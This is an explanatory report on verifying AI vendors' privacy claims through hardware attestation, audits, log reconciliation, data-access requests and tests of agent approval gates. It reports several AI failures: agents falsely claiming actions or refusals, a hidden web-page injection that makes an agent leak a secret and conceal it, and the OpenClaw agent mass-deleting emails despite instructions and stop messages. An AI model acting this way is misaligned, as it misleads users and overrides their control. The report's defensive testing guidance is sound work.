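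Meta's log was weaker here when Trail of Bits examined it. Cloudflare signed a series of dated records, but nothing linked each record to the one before it. Someone who started checking later could confirm the earlier history only by comparing every record with a copy someone else had kept. Meta replied that cheating would require both companies to take part and that later versions would let outsiders check the log cryptographically.

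### What outsiders can inspect

Most popular AI products can't be checked this way. *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 survey, reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents running its models in TEEs. Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock, through which many developers rent models, don't offer TEEs in their APIs either, although both companies sell the underlying hardware protection. According to the survey, the technology is mature enough that vendors could comply if a regulator required it within two or three years.

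The four designs below do use protected hardware. They differ in who looks at the evidence.

| Design | Who checks the server's attestation | What outsiders can inspect | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | The user's device | Published programs and a research version of the system | That the programs match Apple's source code |
| Google, Private AI Compute (November 2025) | Google's own control system | Hashes of the server programs, an open-source connection library and an audit summary | Google, for nearly everything on the server |
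| Meta, Private Processing | WhatsApp for the first server, and that server for the rest | Log entries, two audit reports, some source code and the server images that Meta agreed to publish | That the images match the source, and that the model files are harmless |
| Tinfoil | The user's browser or app | Source code, build records and log entries | GitHub's build, as of September 2025 |

Converge Digest reports that every Apple server presents its attestation to the user's device, which can compare the measurement with a public log. SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection* describes a virtual lab that Apple gave outsiders for studying the software. The system ran only on Apple's own chips until June 2026, when Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would send the most demanding requests to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres.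 Apple still decides which software its devices trust. It promised to publish all the programs and to give researchers access to live machines in a research mode. InfoQ (2026) adds that Apple's rewards for reporting security flaws also cover the machines at Google. However, Apple wrote that the new machines would reach the full set of protections only gradually, over the summer preview, so a test from July can't establish what they do now.

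*Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that Apple repeated its old promise for hardware it doesn't make, and that without a reproducible build nobody outside Apple can match the source code to the running machine. The second objection is correct, but researchers can still match the compiled program to the machine and reverse-engineer it, though this is slower than reading source code. As for the first, using another company's hardware also has an advantage. When Apple both makes the chip and runs the server, the chip's signature is Apple vouching for itself. On Google's machines, Apple says, attestation for the sensitive components rests on at least two roots of trust from independent companies.

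Google's Private AI Compute, which handles AI tasks too large for a phone, gives outsiders the least evidence to check, because Google verifies the attestation itself. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review by the security firm NCC Group (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), describes the process. The phone encrypts data with a key that Google has built into the app. A Google key store decrypts that data only for a server with a valid token. Borg Prime, the system that controls the machines in Google's network, issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The reviewers concluded that user data is well protected from rogue employees, but that "Google, as a whole organization," could decide to expose it. Google could do this by having Borg Prime approve a modified server that copies out all the data.

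The reviewers consider this unavoidable, because Google designs the chips that run the model and could always build in a leak. That's true of the chips, but it doesn't explain why the phone can't examine the ordinary servers' attestation itself. Google plans to let experts inspect that evidence in a later release, and describes the audit as a first step towards "deeper independent verifiability".

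Google has already built something more open for other purposes. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a phone encrypts data only after checking inclusion proofs for both the software that holds the decryption keys and the rules for processing the data. Outsiders can rebuild all of the relevant software from public source code. The design assumes that the maker of the protected hardware and the operator are separate companies that don't conspire, and Google can't offer that separation for its own AI chips. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now uses the same approach to train models for its Android keyboard. Both uses are batch jobs with no user waiting for an answer, but they show that publishing the evidence is practical at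 Google's scale.

Meta has relied more on its system since the audits. In May 2026 it launched Incognito Chat, an AI chat mode that it says even Meta can't read (Reuters, *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp*, 2026). The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp* reports that Meta published a technical paper for outside review and that its servers keep no chat history. In August, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) described questions about verification as still open.

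Tinfoil is the easiest of the four to follow from source code to server, partly because it is small. TikTok has also released the source code of a comparable system, which Sun and Guzzo (2026) present in *Private AI*. But Tinfoil protects less of the information *about* a conversation. Its *Security and Privacy FAQ* acknowledges that the company and its hosting providers see a user's IP address, the timing of messages and the amount of data. Meta and Google send requests through relays run by outside companies so that their own servers don't receive the user's IP address.

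### What the reviews of Meta's system found

Meta hired two firms to examine Private Processing before launch, and both published reports. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) covers the service that summarises WhatsApp messages. NCC spent 115 person-days on its review and, according to CyberInsider, found a strong design with some critical dependencies on other companies. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on its review in February 2025, with full access to the source code, documentation and deployed servers. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 49 findings, 21 from NCC and 28 from Trail of Bits.

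Trail of Bits rated eight of its findings as high severity. Most of the serious flaws would have let a malicious insider at Meta compromise a step in the chain of trust while the client still saw a valid attestation. Trail of Bits found no sign that Meta could see messages during processing or kept them afterwards.

| Link | Weakness | What an insider could have done | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
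| Measurement | The server loaded some settings after the processor had measured it | Make it load spying code | Allow only fixed settings with restricted values |
| Measurement | The measurement left out tables that describe the hardware | Invent a device that reads protected memory | Compare the tables with a measured hash |
| Signed report | The client believed the firmware's own account of its patch level | Hide firmware with known holes | Check the level against AMD's certificate |
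| Signed report | The report contained no random number from the client | Reuse one stolen report and key indefinitely | Tie each report to one connection |
| Log | The client accepted entries from unmonitored test logs | Register a malicious server where nobody was looking | Accept only named, trusted logs |
| GPU | The server never checked the GPU's attestation | Insert a fake GPU that records data | Check it before the service starts |

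One of the settings in the first row, LD_PRELOAD, makes a Linux program load an extra file of code when it starts. An insider could have used it to load code that copied every message to another server. The measurement would have stayed the same, because the processor had finished hashing before the setting arrived. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that anything outside the measurement should be treated as hostile.

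Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems and partly fixed four. It left the other eight open, all of low or informational severity, and gave a reason for each. Meta only partly fixed two of the eight high-severity problems. For example, outsiders still couldn't reproduce the server images, though Meta had begun to base them on open-source components.

It also helps to read reports on fixes closely, because the summary can contradict the details. In one finding, the hash of a folder of model files left out the file names, so someone could swap the names without changing the hash. The audit's executive summary lists this problem as resolved, but the detailed finding and the appendix list it as unresolved, with Meta's reply that these files can't run code and that its internal controls make the attack difficult. The audit's totals only add up if the problem is unresolved.

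Both reviews are from 2025 and focus on message summaries. They are good evidence that Meta took the design seriously, but weaker evidence about the code behind Incognito Chat a year later.

### Venice and other small providers

In August 2026, Juraj Bednar audited the encrypted service of Venice, a company that sells access to many AI models. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* discloses that Bednar wrote a proxy program that encrypts prompts for Venice, so the audit partly tests the auditor's own tool. The program runs on the user's machine, verifies an Intel TDX attestation and encrypts the prompt with the key in that attestation.

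Venice's own servers see only encrypted text. But decryption happens at a gateway run by another company, Phala, and not on the machine with the model. The gateway passes the readable prompt to a second protected server, which passes it to a GPU. Bednar verified the chain as far as that second server and found several weaknesses:

- The gateway runs a development version of its system software and compiles its code when it starts, so the attestation doesn't pin down one exact program.
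- Someone may be able to install a key that gives the operator full remote control, and the attestation doesn't reveal whether anyone has.
- The measured settings allow public logs and detailed error messages, which could expose fragments of failed requests.
- The gateway records whether the next server passed its check but, on Venice's route, doesn't stop if it failed.
- The measurements cover neither the software that serves the model nor the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model itself.

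The fourth weakness undermines the usual argument for checking only the first machine. According to Bednar's explanation of the design, the gateway refuses to continue after a failed check, but the audit found that it only records the failure. The second weakness may matter even more, because anyone with full control of the gateway could read prompts after decryption. None of this shows that Venice or Phala read any prompts. Bednar still prefers the service to a bare promise not to keep logs, which seems fair, but the proven claim is much narrower than "private inference". Bednar's post includes no reply from Venice. It also reports that the encrypted route can't properly carry an agent's tool calls, so coding agents tend to break after a few exchanges.

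Andrew Miller compares several such providers on a public page, *Is private inference real yet?*, which a program updates daily by requesting their attestations. The May 2026 version lists 22 entries from four providers, mostly individual models. Only one, a model at Venice, passed every automatic check that applied to it. Many failures came from timeouts, missing models or evidence that the program couldn't obtain, so a red mark means "not verified" rather than "insecure". All six Tinfoil entries failed in this way, although Miller gives Tinfoil the higher of the page's two grades because of a separate audit.

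RedPill, another provider, had a more serious failure. It got the lower grade because its Phala-hosted models ran a development system that gave the operator remote access. Attestation made this detectable, but only to people who read the measured startup script. Miller notes that RedPill could fix this by switching to the system's production version.

The comparison also describes a model swap. On 5 May 2026, a client that pins every part of NEAR AI's service requested the model DeepSeek-V3.1, but a different one, Qwen3.5-122B, responded. NEAR AI hadn't announced the change. The client detected it by comparing the name of the attested model with the name it had requested, a check most users wouldn't think to make.

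### Physical attacks and the operator

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections. They placed a device between the processor and its memory and used the encrypted traffic to recover secrets, including keys for signing attestations. The first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, works on current memory, and SecurityWeek reports that it affects Intel TDX and the latest version of AMD SEV-SNP. TEE.fail also defeats NVIDIA's GPU attestation because that attestation relies on the protected machine around the GPU.

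In the most worrying result, described in the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the researchers forged a TDX report with nonsense measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. If an attacker instead filled in the measurement of an approved release, a client that carries out every check correctly would accept the forgery.

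Intel responds in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind were already outside what its product promises to stop. AMD takes the same position and plans no fix, according to The Hacker News (2025), which also reports no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside the laboratory. The researchers suggest software countermeasures but expect them to be expensive. Intel's and AMD's documents had always excluded such attacks, but AI vendors advertise the same chips as protection *from the operator*, who is the party most likely to have physical access to them.

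Attestation therefore remains useful against a remote intruder or an administrator without physical access to the servers. Against an operator willing to tamper with its own machines, it is only as reliable as the physical controls. If a small provider rents its servers, the main risk may come from the company that owns them.

Vendors can narrow this gap in a few ways, but each still requires some trust. Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, append-only list of the hardware in its Google Cloud fleet and has published an Ernst & Young report on how it sets up Private Cloud Compute machines (Apple, 2026). Meta publishes a hash of each approved chip's certificate, which makes it harder to secretly add an unknown chip, though Trail of Bits notes that outsiders can't confirm the condition of the chips on the list. Relays hide from the operator who sent each request, so it can't steer one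 person's messages to a machine it has broken into. This protection fails if the relay company cooperates with the operator.

### Gaps behind a valid attestation

A genuine chip with the right measurement can still leak data through a flaw in the measured code. Somebody has to review that code, which is easier when there is less of it. In October 2026, Tinfoil announced that it had replaced about a million lines of startup firmware with 300 lines of low-level code built for its own machines, which is few enough for one person to read closely.

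Model weights need separate treatment because they are often too large or too secret to publish. Tinfoil says its attestation covers them. Meta records their hashes but shows the files only to reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. Comparing hashes would reveal a secret swap of the model, but outsiders can't tell from a hash how an unpublished model behaves.

Side channels leak information without anyone breaking the encryption, for example through the length or timing of a message. NCC noted that an eavesdropper could work out the length of a prompt and its answer because Google's connections didn't pad messages to a standard size. Trail of Bits found a subtler case at Meta, where the program that splits text into pieces for the model accesses different parts of the processor's fast memory for different words. An operator watching those patterns might recover some of the text.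 The auditors didn't attempt the attack, and Meta left the issue open while it follows the research. Cheu and colleagues also exclude side channels from their system's guarantees.

Private data can also leak through logs. NCC found that Google's developers could view the error output of a crashed server, and advised Google to show that private data never reaches that output. Google replied that its systems automatically strip variable text from such messages and that it tests for mistakes. NCC's consultants couldn't open Google's internal tools, so they watched over a shared screen as Google crashed the three main programs. An attestation that covered the logging settings, and that outsiders could read, would have let anyone check part of Google's claim.

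Somebody also has to run the checks properly. Miller found that a verifier published by Phala decoded the signed statements about Intel and NVIDIA hardware with signature checking turned off, so it would accept a forged one. Venice's published instructions for AI agents included none of the standard verification steps. An agent that followed them would have encrypted its prompts with whatever key it first received, and its user would still have seen a working encrypted connection. A verifier in a web page has a related weakness, because the page can load new code on every visit, so a vendor could serve one user a verifier that approves everything. *Building a Browser-Native Verification Stack for Tinfoil* (Servan-Schreiber and Berra, 2025) describes such a verifier, and Tinfoil publishes its source code so that cautious customers can compile and keep their own copy.

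## Using logs and data exports as evidence

Attestation can establish which program a server runs, but checking what that program did with a particular person's file requires records. An AI agent that sends an email usually leaves four records: its own account of what it did, a transcript on the user's device, an entry in the vendor's logs, and a message on the mail server. Each comes from a different source and has different gaps, so a checker often learns the most from the points where they disagree.

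### Who writes each record

| Record | Who writes it | Who can alter it | What it tends to omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The model | The model, or anyone whose instructions reach it | Anything the model doesn't mention |
| Transcript on the device | The client | The user, and any program running under the user's account | The client's telemetry, and whatever a script did without printing it |
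| Vendor's export or audit log | The vendor's servers | The vendor and, in part, the customer's administrators | Often the text of conversations, and some products and periods |
| Records of the systems acted upon | The mail server, repository or database | That system's administrators, possibly including the agent | Failed attempts, many reads, and sometimes who acted |

The agent's own account is the weakest of these sources. In Khurdi's office tests, a model made a change and then reported that it had refused. *Working With Claude Code Transcripts*, a blog post, describes a programmer who asked Claude to keep a transcript of their sessions. Claude often skipped the job or wrote summaries instead. Claude Code, the program around the model, had been saving a complete transcript all along, but Claude never mentioned this when asked.

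Vendors' logs vary a lot in what they hold, even within one company. Anthropic says its audit log export for Enterprise customers covers the last 180 days and gives identifiers for chats but not their titles or contents, though the list of events it records includes the new name of any renamed chat. A second service, described in Anthropic's *Compliance API*, gives Enterprise customers the chats themselves and transcripts of agent sessions. It also lets a customer's administrators delete chats and files, so the vendor isn't the only party that could remove them.

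The fuller record is also incomplete. Anthropic notes in a training course that it captures some records, including transcripts of sessions on members' machines, only while the customer has the Compliance API switched on. A company that switches it on after an incident will find no such transcripts from before. According to Anthropic's documentation, sessions under zero data retention don't appear in the lists, and a direct request for one returns a "not found" error. That error is correct if Anthropic stored nothing, but a server that kept a hidden copy could return it too.

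Anthropic's activity feed can help customers check promises about who reads their data. According to Anthropic's documentation, one type of event records that an Anthropic employee accessed a customer's data "under a permitted access reason". Such an entry is good evidence that somebody looked, but the lack of one is weaker evidence that nobody did, since it depends on Anthropic's own systems having recorded every access.

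Microsoft's audit log for its Copilot assistant records who used it, when and where, and which files or emails it accessed. Microsoft keeps the entries for 180 days by default. It warns that for agents customers build in Copilot Studio, the log contains an identifier for the conversation but not its text.

Logs from the systems an agent acts on are the best evidence of what it changed, because neither the agent nor its vendor normally writes them. Their common weakness is that they may not identify the agent. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. Others let agents use a person's login, so a mail server may record that Maria sent a message when her agent sent it.

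### The transcripts that Claude Code saves

Claude Code writes each session to a text file in `~/.claude/projects`, with one entry per line. Anthropic says that anything that passes through a tool ends up there, including file contents, command output and pasted text, so if the agent reads a file of passwords, the transcript contains those passwords. An unofficial guide, *Claude Code Transcript Format*, lists the fields that help with matching. Every line has a timestamp, the program version, its own identifier and the identifier of the line before it. Each tool result also has the number of the call that produced it and a mark if the call failed.

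A user can learn from this transcript which commands the agent ran, which files it opened and what came back. The transcript doesn't show what telemetry the client sent to Anthropic. It also records only what a script prints, so if a script uploads a folder without reporting it, the transcript may show only the word "done".

Claude Code also deletes these files after 30 days by default, according to Anthropic. An article on the March source leak said it keeps them indefinitely, but Willison (2025) had complained about the deletion the previous October. Willison's remedy was to set `cleanupPeriodDays` to 99999, or about 274 years. Sessions from the Claude desktop app are an exception, since version 2.1.248 and later keep them indefinitely unless a setting limits their age.

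Anthropic doesn't encrypt the transcripts, and only the operating system's file permissions protect them. An agent that can run commands as the user could therefore, in principle, edit its own transcript. The identifiers that link one line to the next would reveal a clumsy deletion but not a careful one, because they are labels rather than hashes of the contents. Testers should copy the files as soon as a session ends and record their hashes:

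```
mkdir -p ~/evidence
cp -R ~/.claude/projects ~/evidence/run01
cd ~/evidence
find run01 -type f -exec shasum -a 256 {} + > run01-hashes.txt
grep -rl "quillfern-07" run01
```

An empty folder doesn't prove that nothing happened, because users can switch transcripts off with an environment variable or delete them with `claude purge`.

### Apple's report of requests sent to its servers

Apple's devices handle some AI tasks themselves and send others to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's protected servers. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) traced this choice to a background process that doesn't show the user where a task is handled. They also found no setting for using only local models. On macOS 15.4, text stayed on the Mac when it was proofread or rewritten, but went to Apple when it was summarised or turned into a list.

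Apple's exportable report makes these requests visible. Users switch it on under Privacy & Security in Settings and choose a window of 15 minutes or seven days. A Mac saves the report as Apple_Intelligence_Report.json. According to AppleInsider's *How to read the Apple Intelligence Report in iOS 18.1*, each entry in the 2024 beta held the time, an identifier, sometimes the text involved, details of the software components used, and other content that looked like gibberish to human readers.

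Many people who export the report find nothing in it, according to heise online's *Data protection report for Apple Intelligence is still rare*. The file may be empty because the device handled everything locally, or because the user changed the reporting window just before exporting. Apple said in a statement in September 2026 that the report may also miss recent requests if Face ID or Touch ID is temporarily disabled. A tester therefore needs a positive control, which involves setting the window first, summarising a text that contains one canary, proofreading a text that contains another, and then exporting the report. On the version that Dittmar and colleagues tested, only the summarised text should have produced an entry.

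This test can also show whether Mail makes its automatic preview summaries locally, which their paper leaves unclear. The text says that once a user enables Apple's AI features, all their emails go to Apple's servers for summarising, but the table lists these preview summaries as local. A user can email themselves a canary, let the preview appear without pressing "Summarize", and look for an entry. The answer may change with the next update. Dittmar's table lists Image Playground as making its pictures locally, but Apple's September statement says that Image Playground sends the description to the servers.

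Apple's report covers requests to Private Cloud Compute and to extensions such as outside chatbots, but not everything that leaves the device. Apple's description of the report doesn't mention the web searches that the same features can make. Apple's software writes the report and could omit a request through a bug or by design. On a Mac, a sceptic can compare the report's timestamps with the network activity of `privatecloudcomputed`, which Dittmar and colleagues identified as the process that sends requests.

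### Matching the records

Reconciliation means performing a known list of actions and checking whether every record contains all of them and nothing else. It takes an afternoon and catches faults that a reviewer would miss by checking only one record.

1. Give the agent its own accounts on a test mailbox, repository and file store, so that their logs can tell it from you. Switch on every log before you start.
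2. Write the list of actions in advance and put a different canary in each. Mix sending, changing and reading, because logs often treat these differently.
3. Do one action by hand and note when each system records it. This reveals clocks that disagree and logs in another time zone.
4. Have the agent perform the actions at least two minutes apart. Some logs hold no content, and there the time is all you have to match on.
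5. Ask the agent for a numbered account of what it did before it sees any logs.
6. Copy the transcript, export the vendor's log, and fetch the other systems' logs yourself rather than through the agent. Export the vendor's log again the next day in case entries arrive late.
7. Make a table with a row for each action and a column for each record. Then go through the records in the other direction and look for entries that match no row.
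8. Repeat any action that produced a gap.

In an invented example, a tester has an agent send eight emails (actions 1 to 8), make six commits to a repository (9 to 14) and read six files on a shared drive (15 to 20). The vendor promises an audit log that records every tool call.

| Record | Actions found | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account | 20 | None |
| Local transcript | 19 | 14 |
| Vendor's audit log | 18 | 14 and 17 |
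| Mail server, repository and drive | 19 | 14 |

The agent reported action 14 but never performed it. The action's canary, "quillfern-14", appears in the transcript only in the tester's instruction and the agent's closing message, not in a tool call, and the repository has no commit for this action. A plain text search of the transcript would have counted the action as found.

Action 17 is missing only from the vendor's log, and it is still missing from the next day's export. The tester notices that the agent opened this file through the drive's search function and the other five by name. When the agent reads files through search five more times, the log omits those reads too. The tester can now report that the log omits files opened through search, and the vendor can reproduce the problem.

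The most alarming finding would be an entry that appears only in the mail server's log. It might be an automatic retry of a message that timed out, but it might also mean that a helper process sent mail that the transcript didn't record.

Even if all 19 real actions had appeared in the vendor's log, the log could still be missing up to about 15% of such events, by the same calculation as for clean traffic captures. A tester who opened files only by name could have opened 300 without finding the fault.

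### An untouched log with missing events

Many vendors advertise audit logs that nobody can alter, usually because each entry contains a hash of the one before it. These hashes can reveal that an entry was removed, but not that an event was never recorded. In the invented example, the vendor could have hashed and signed every entry, and all the signatures would have been valid even though action 17 was missing.

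In 2025, Microsoft's Copilot audit log missed some file accesses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* reports that Microsoft rated the flaw "important", fixed it on 17 August and chose not to notify customers. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Redmond, 2025) notes that, after the fix, the records included details of the SharePoint files Copilot had consulted for an answer. Anyone using older logs as evidence that a person never saw a file through Copilot should be cautious.

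To confirm that a log is complete, a checker needs either a second record from an independent source or a system in which an event can't happen until it has been logged.

### Making disclosure wait for the log

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, a proposal from November 2026, describes CORDE, a system for AI services that run inside trusted execution environments so that their providers can't read users' prompts. Keeping all user data inside is impractical because an agent has to send queries to search engines, and a provider may need some information to diagnose faults or detect abuse. CORDE therefore keeps user data inside by default and releases it only after recording the exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log the user can read.

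The threat model covers a provider that cares about its reputation. It will look at private data if it can do so unnoticed, and may alter the log or show the user a different one, but it won't do anything that leaves visible evidence, such as declaring data in a code that only it can read. The design also depends on the hardware protection, so an operator able to carry out the physical attacks of 2025 could defeat it. The threat model excludes side channels and anything a recipient later does with the data.

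CORDE uses two protected machines, one that runs the agent and model and another that keeps the log, called the ledger:

1. Before sending a prompt, the user's client verifies the attestation of the first machine and confirms which ledger it writes to. A public key that belongs to that ledger alone identifies it.
2. When the agent wants to send something out, its software submits a declaration to the ledger.
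3. The ledger stores the declaration, gives it the next number in that user's series and confirms that it has done so.
4. Only then does the data leave. Without a confirmation, it stays inside.
5. Later, the user asks the ledger for all their records and includes a fresh random number. The ledger signs the random number together with the latest number in the series.

The user then checks that nothing is missing. If the ledger has signed "latest = 5", the possible results look like this:

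```
records received: 1 2 3 5      reject, 4 is missing
records received: 1 2 3 4      reject, 5 is missing
records received: 1 2 3 4 5    accept
```

The random number stops the provider from replaying an old signed answer from when the series ended at 4. The key from step 1 stops the provider from declaring data to one ledger and showing the user a different ledger. If the ledger crashes permanently, its replacement gets a new key, so the user sees an error rather than a shorter list that looks complete.

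Step 4 is the hardest to guarantee because it has to hold for every route by which data could leave. CORDE's programming library labels each piece of user data with its owner and blocks it from being passed to an outside service until the ledger has confirmed the declaration. A separate checker searches the agent's code, including the outside libraries it uses, for other ways data could leave, such as being written to a file. It checked 41,622 statements in under eight minutes. But it doesn't examine vLLM, the program that runs the model. The design assumes vLLM keeps data inside, so users would need to review it themselves or rely on an auditor.

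In the main test, the researchers ran an agent through 723 tasks using simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. They also recorded requests on the receiving side, and all 13,402 matched declarations one-to-one, including the arguments. This applies the reconciliation procedure on a large scale and is strong evidence about requests made through the agent's tools, but it doesn't test for leaks that bypass those tools. When the researchers deliberately made the ledger fail, no data got out. Altered, missing and replayed records all failed the user's check.

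The average task took 154.34 seconds with declarations and 153.66 without, a difference of 0.44%. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks in each set-up, but this doesn't affect the comparison.

A demonstration with made-up data shows why a user would want such a log. A user told an agent a secret reference number, asked it not to send the number anywhere, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's page contained a hidden malicious instruction to put the number in a web address, open that address and not mention doing so. The agent complied and told the user only the opening hours, but the log recorded the full address, including the secret number.

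However, the stated reason in that entry was "execute the model-selected external tool", which would fit any request the agent made, so the user could spot the leak only by reading the contents. With about 18 declarations per task in the main test, few people would read them all, and most users would need a program that searches the log for their sensitive data.

### Asking the vendor for your data

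Users of ordinary services have no such ledger, but they can ask the vendor for the data it holds on them. Many chatbots have a button for exporting the chat history. TechRadar's *I tried Proton's AI Paper Trail tool* describes a free program from the privacy company Proton that analyses exports from ChatGPT or Claude. The program rated the journalist "easy" to profile and put a four-figure dollar value on their data for advertising. Proton's model inferred that profile from the chats, so the profile isn't evidence that OpenAI holds one. Uploading an export also gives a second company the whole history, and the user has to trust another promise to delete it.

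An access request under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or its British counterpart goes further than a product's export button, because it covers all the personal data the company holds about the requester. That can include telemetry linked to an account, safety flags and support tickets. The company must also explain why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it plans to keep it. It normally has one month to respond, which it can extend by two more for complex requests, and it may withhold some material to protect other people's rights.

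Two 2023 rulings by the EU's Court of Justice make these requests more useful for checking vendors. In a case against the Austrian postal service, the court held that people can normally learn the names of those who received their data, not just categories such as "advertising partners". In a case about a Finnish bank, it held that people can learn when and why staff looked at their data, though usually not which employees did. A chatbot user can therefore ask which trackers received their conversation titles and whether anyone at the company has opened their chats.

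The vendor writes the answer, so the user should prepare a way to check it:

1. Months ahead, create a few chats with canaries and delete some of them. Note the dates and the deletion period that the vendor promises.
2. Capture the client's traffic and list the identifiers it sends, such as a device number or email address.
3. When the deletion period has passed, send the request. Ask for analytics records, named recipients and dates of staff access as well as chats.
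4. Search the answer for each canary and identifier.

If a canary from a deleted chat appears in the vendor's answer, the vendor has broken its promise to delete, unless one of its stated exceptions applies. If the canary is missing, the vendor may have deleted the chat, or it may have searched only its main database. The chats that the user didn't delete serve as a control, because an answer that omits them is incomplete.

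Users can press a vendor harder by citing identifiers from the traffic capture. If someone logs in to Claude Code with a Claude account, a complete answer to their request should include the analytics events that reportedly carry their email address, or explain what happened to those events. Anthropic might have deleted them or removed the address on arrival, and either would be a legitimate explanation. The user can't verify the explanation from outside, but they would have a specific written statement to give a regulator with the power to inspect the servers.

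## Testing whether an agent asks before it acts

Logs help after an agent has acted, but a vendor that says its agent "asks before acting" is promising that certain actions will wait until a person agrees. Users can test this promise well because the agent works on accounts and files they control. They first need to know which part of the system has to stop the action.

### Three places for the same rule

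The simplest place to put a rule about asking first is the model's context, which is all the text the model can draw on when it chooses its next step. A user types "check with me first", or a team writes its rules into a file that the agent loads at the start of each session. Only the model enforces such a rule. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 56 of them, the model didn't follow an explicit instruction. It ignored the instruction in 38 of these cases, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the context during a long session (some reports involve both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that was no longer in its context. These counts show how agents fail but not how often, because people rarely report sessions in which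 an agent behaved correctly.

With a permission gate, the program around the model compares each proposed action with a set of rules and then runs it, refuses it or asks the user. This works even if the model has lost every instruction it received, but the gate stops only the actions its rules cover. Most coding agents have built-in tools for reading and editing files, plus a shell that can run any command, and a rule for the built-in tools often doesn't apply to the shell. Zhong and colleagues found this gap in 77 reports.

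The operating system or the account can also set a limit. If the agent's login to a mailbox allows reading but not deleting, any attempt to delete mail fails, even if the gate allows it. But this kind of limit blocks actions without asking the user for approval. It also doesn't protect against harmful use of the access it permits, so an agent that may write to a folder can still empty it. Some products weaken the limit by offering to rerun a command outside the sandbox, a restricted area for running programs, when it fails inside. The limit then depends on how the user answers.

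| Where the rule is | What it guarantees if the model errs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the context | Nothing | The model ignores, misreads or loses it |
| Permission gate | Covered actions wait for an answer | Uncovered actions, saved approvals, a mode that skips the question |
| Operating system or account | The forbidden action fails | Any damage within the limit |

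Careful operators combine safeguards. OpenAI says it runs persistent agents internally with sandboxing, automatic review and a separate identity for each agent. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem that lets the agent work but keeps its changes apart from the real files until the user accepts them. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. The researchers tested their own tool on a small set of tasks, but the idea is attractive because the user reviews the actual changes rather than a command that might change something.

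### The OpenClaw deletions of February 2026

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computer and direct through a chat app. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran it on a Mac mini. It had handled a small test mailbox well for weeks before she pointed it at her real inbox. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to".

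The agent started deleting emails. Yue's screenshot shows it running one command after another, including one, which it labelled a "nuclear option", to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. A minute later she wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

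Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. Goldman (2026) writes in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that it deleted the entire inbox. The smaller figure fits the screenshot better, since the command it shows excluded recent mail and the keep list.

Yue attributed the failure to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session outgrows that limit, the agent program replaces the older part with a summary. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the model continues without it. Yue said her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that the instruction was lost. The toy inbox had been too small to trigger it, so weeks of success there had never tested whether the agent would still follow the instruction after compaction.

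This is plausible, but it is Yue's own diagnosis, and she wasn't sure it was complete. She had earlier removed every line she could find in the agent's instruction files that told it to "be proactive", but she thought she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the stop messages, which arrived while it was deleting. Perhaps OpenClaw delivered them to the model only after a batch of commands had finished, but that's a guess.

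Afterwards, the agent admitted that it had broken her instruction. It wrote that it had saved a hard rule to its memory (show the plan, get approval, then execute) and added, "It won't happen again". A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message if the program reloads it each time. But it is still an instruction in the model's context, so the model can fail to follow it.

The agent broke a rule that Yue had set, not a guarantee from OpenClaw. Fortune (2026) quotes the opening line of the product's website, "Clears your inbox, sends emails, manages your calendar", which advertises what the tool can do but doesn't mention asking first. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* adds that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, had already said the tool wasn't finished. The case shows how little protection an instruction gives when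 a model has permission to delete, not that a vendor broke a promise.

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* documentation, the computer that runs the commands enforces a permission gate, and a command runs only if the policy, a list of allowed commands and, where required, the user's approval all allow it. But according to a copy of the documentation from May 2026, commands run without approval by default, unless the user tightens the settings. That copy dates from three months after the incident and doesn't show Yue's settings, though the uninterrupted commands in her screenshot suggest that no gate was active. A gate that required approval for every command would have held up the first deletion whether or not compaction had occurred, and a mailbox login without permission to delete would have prevented it.

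### Defaults and saved approvals

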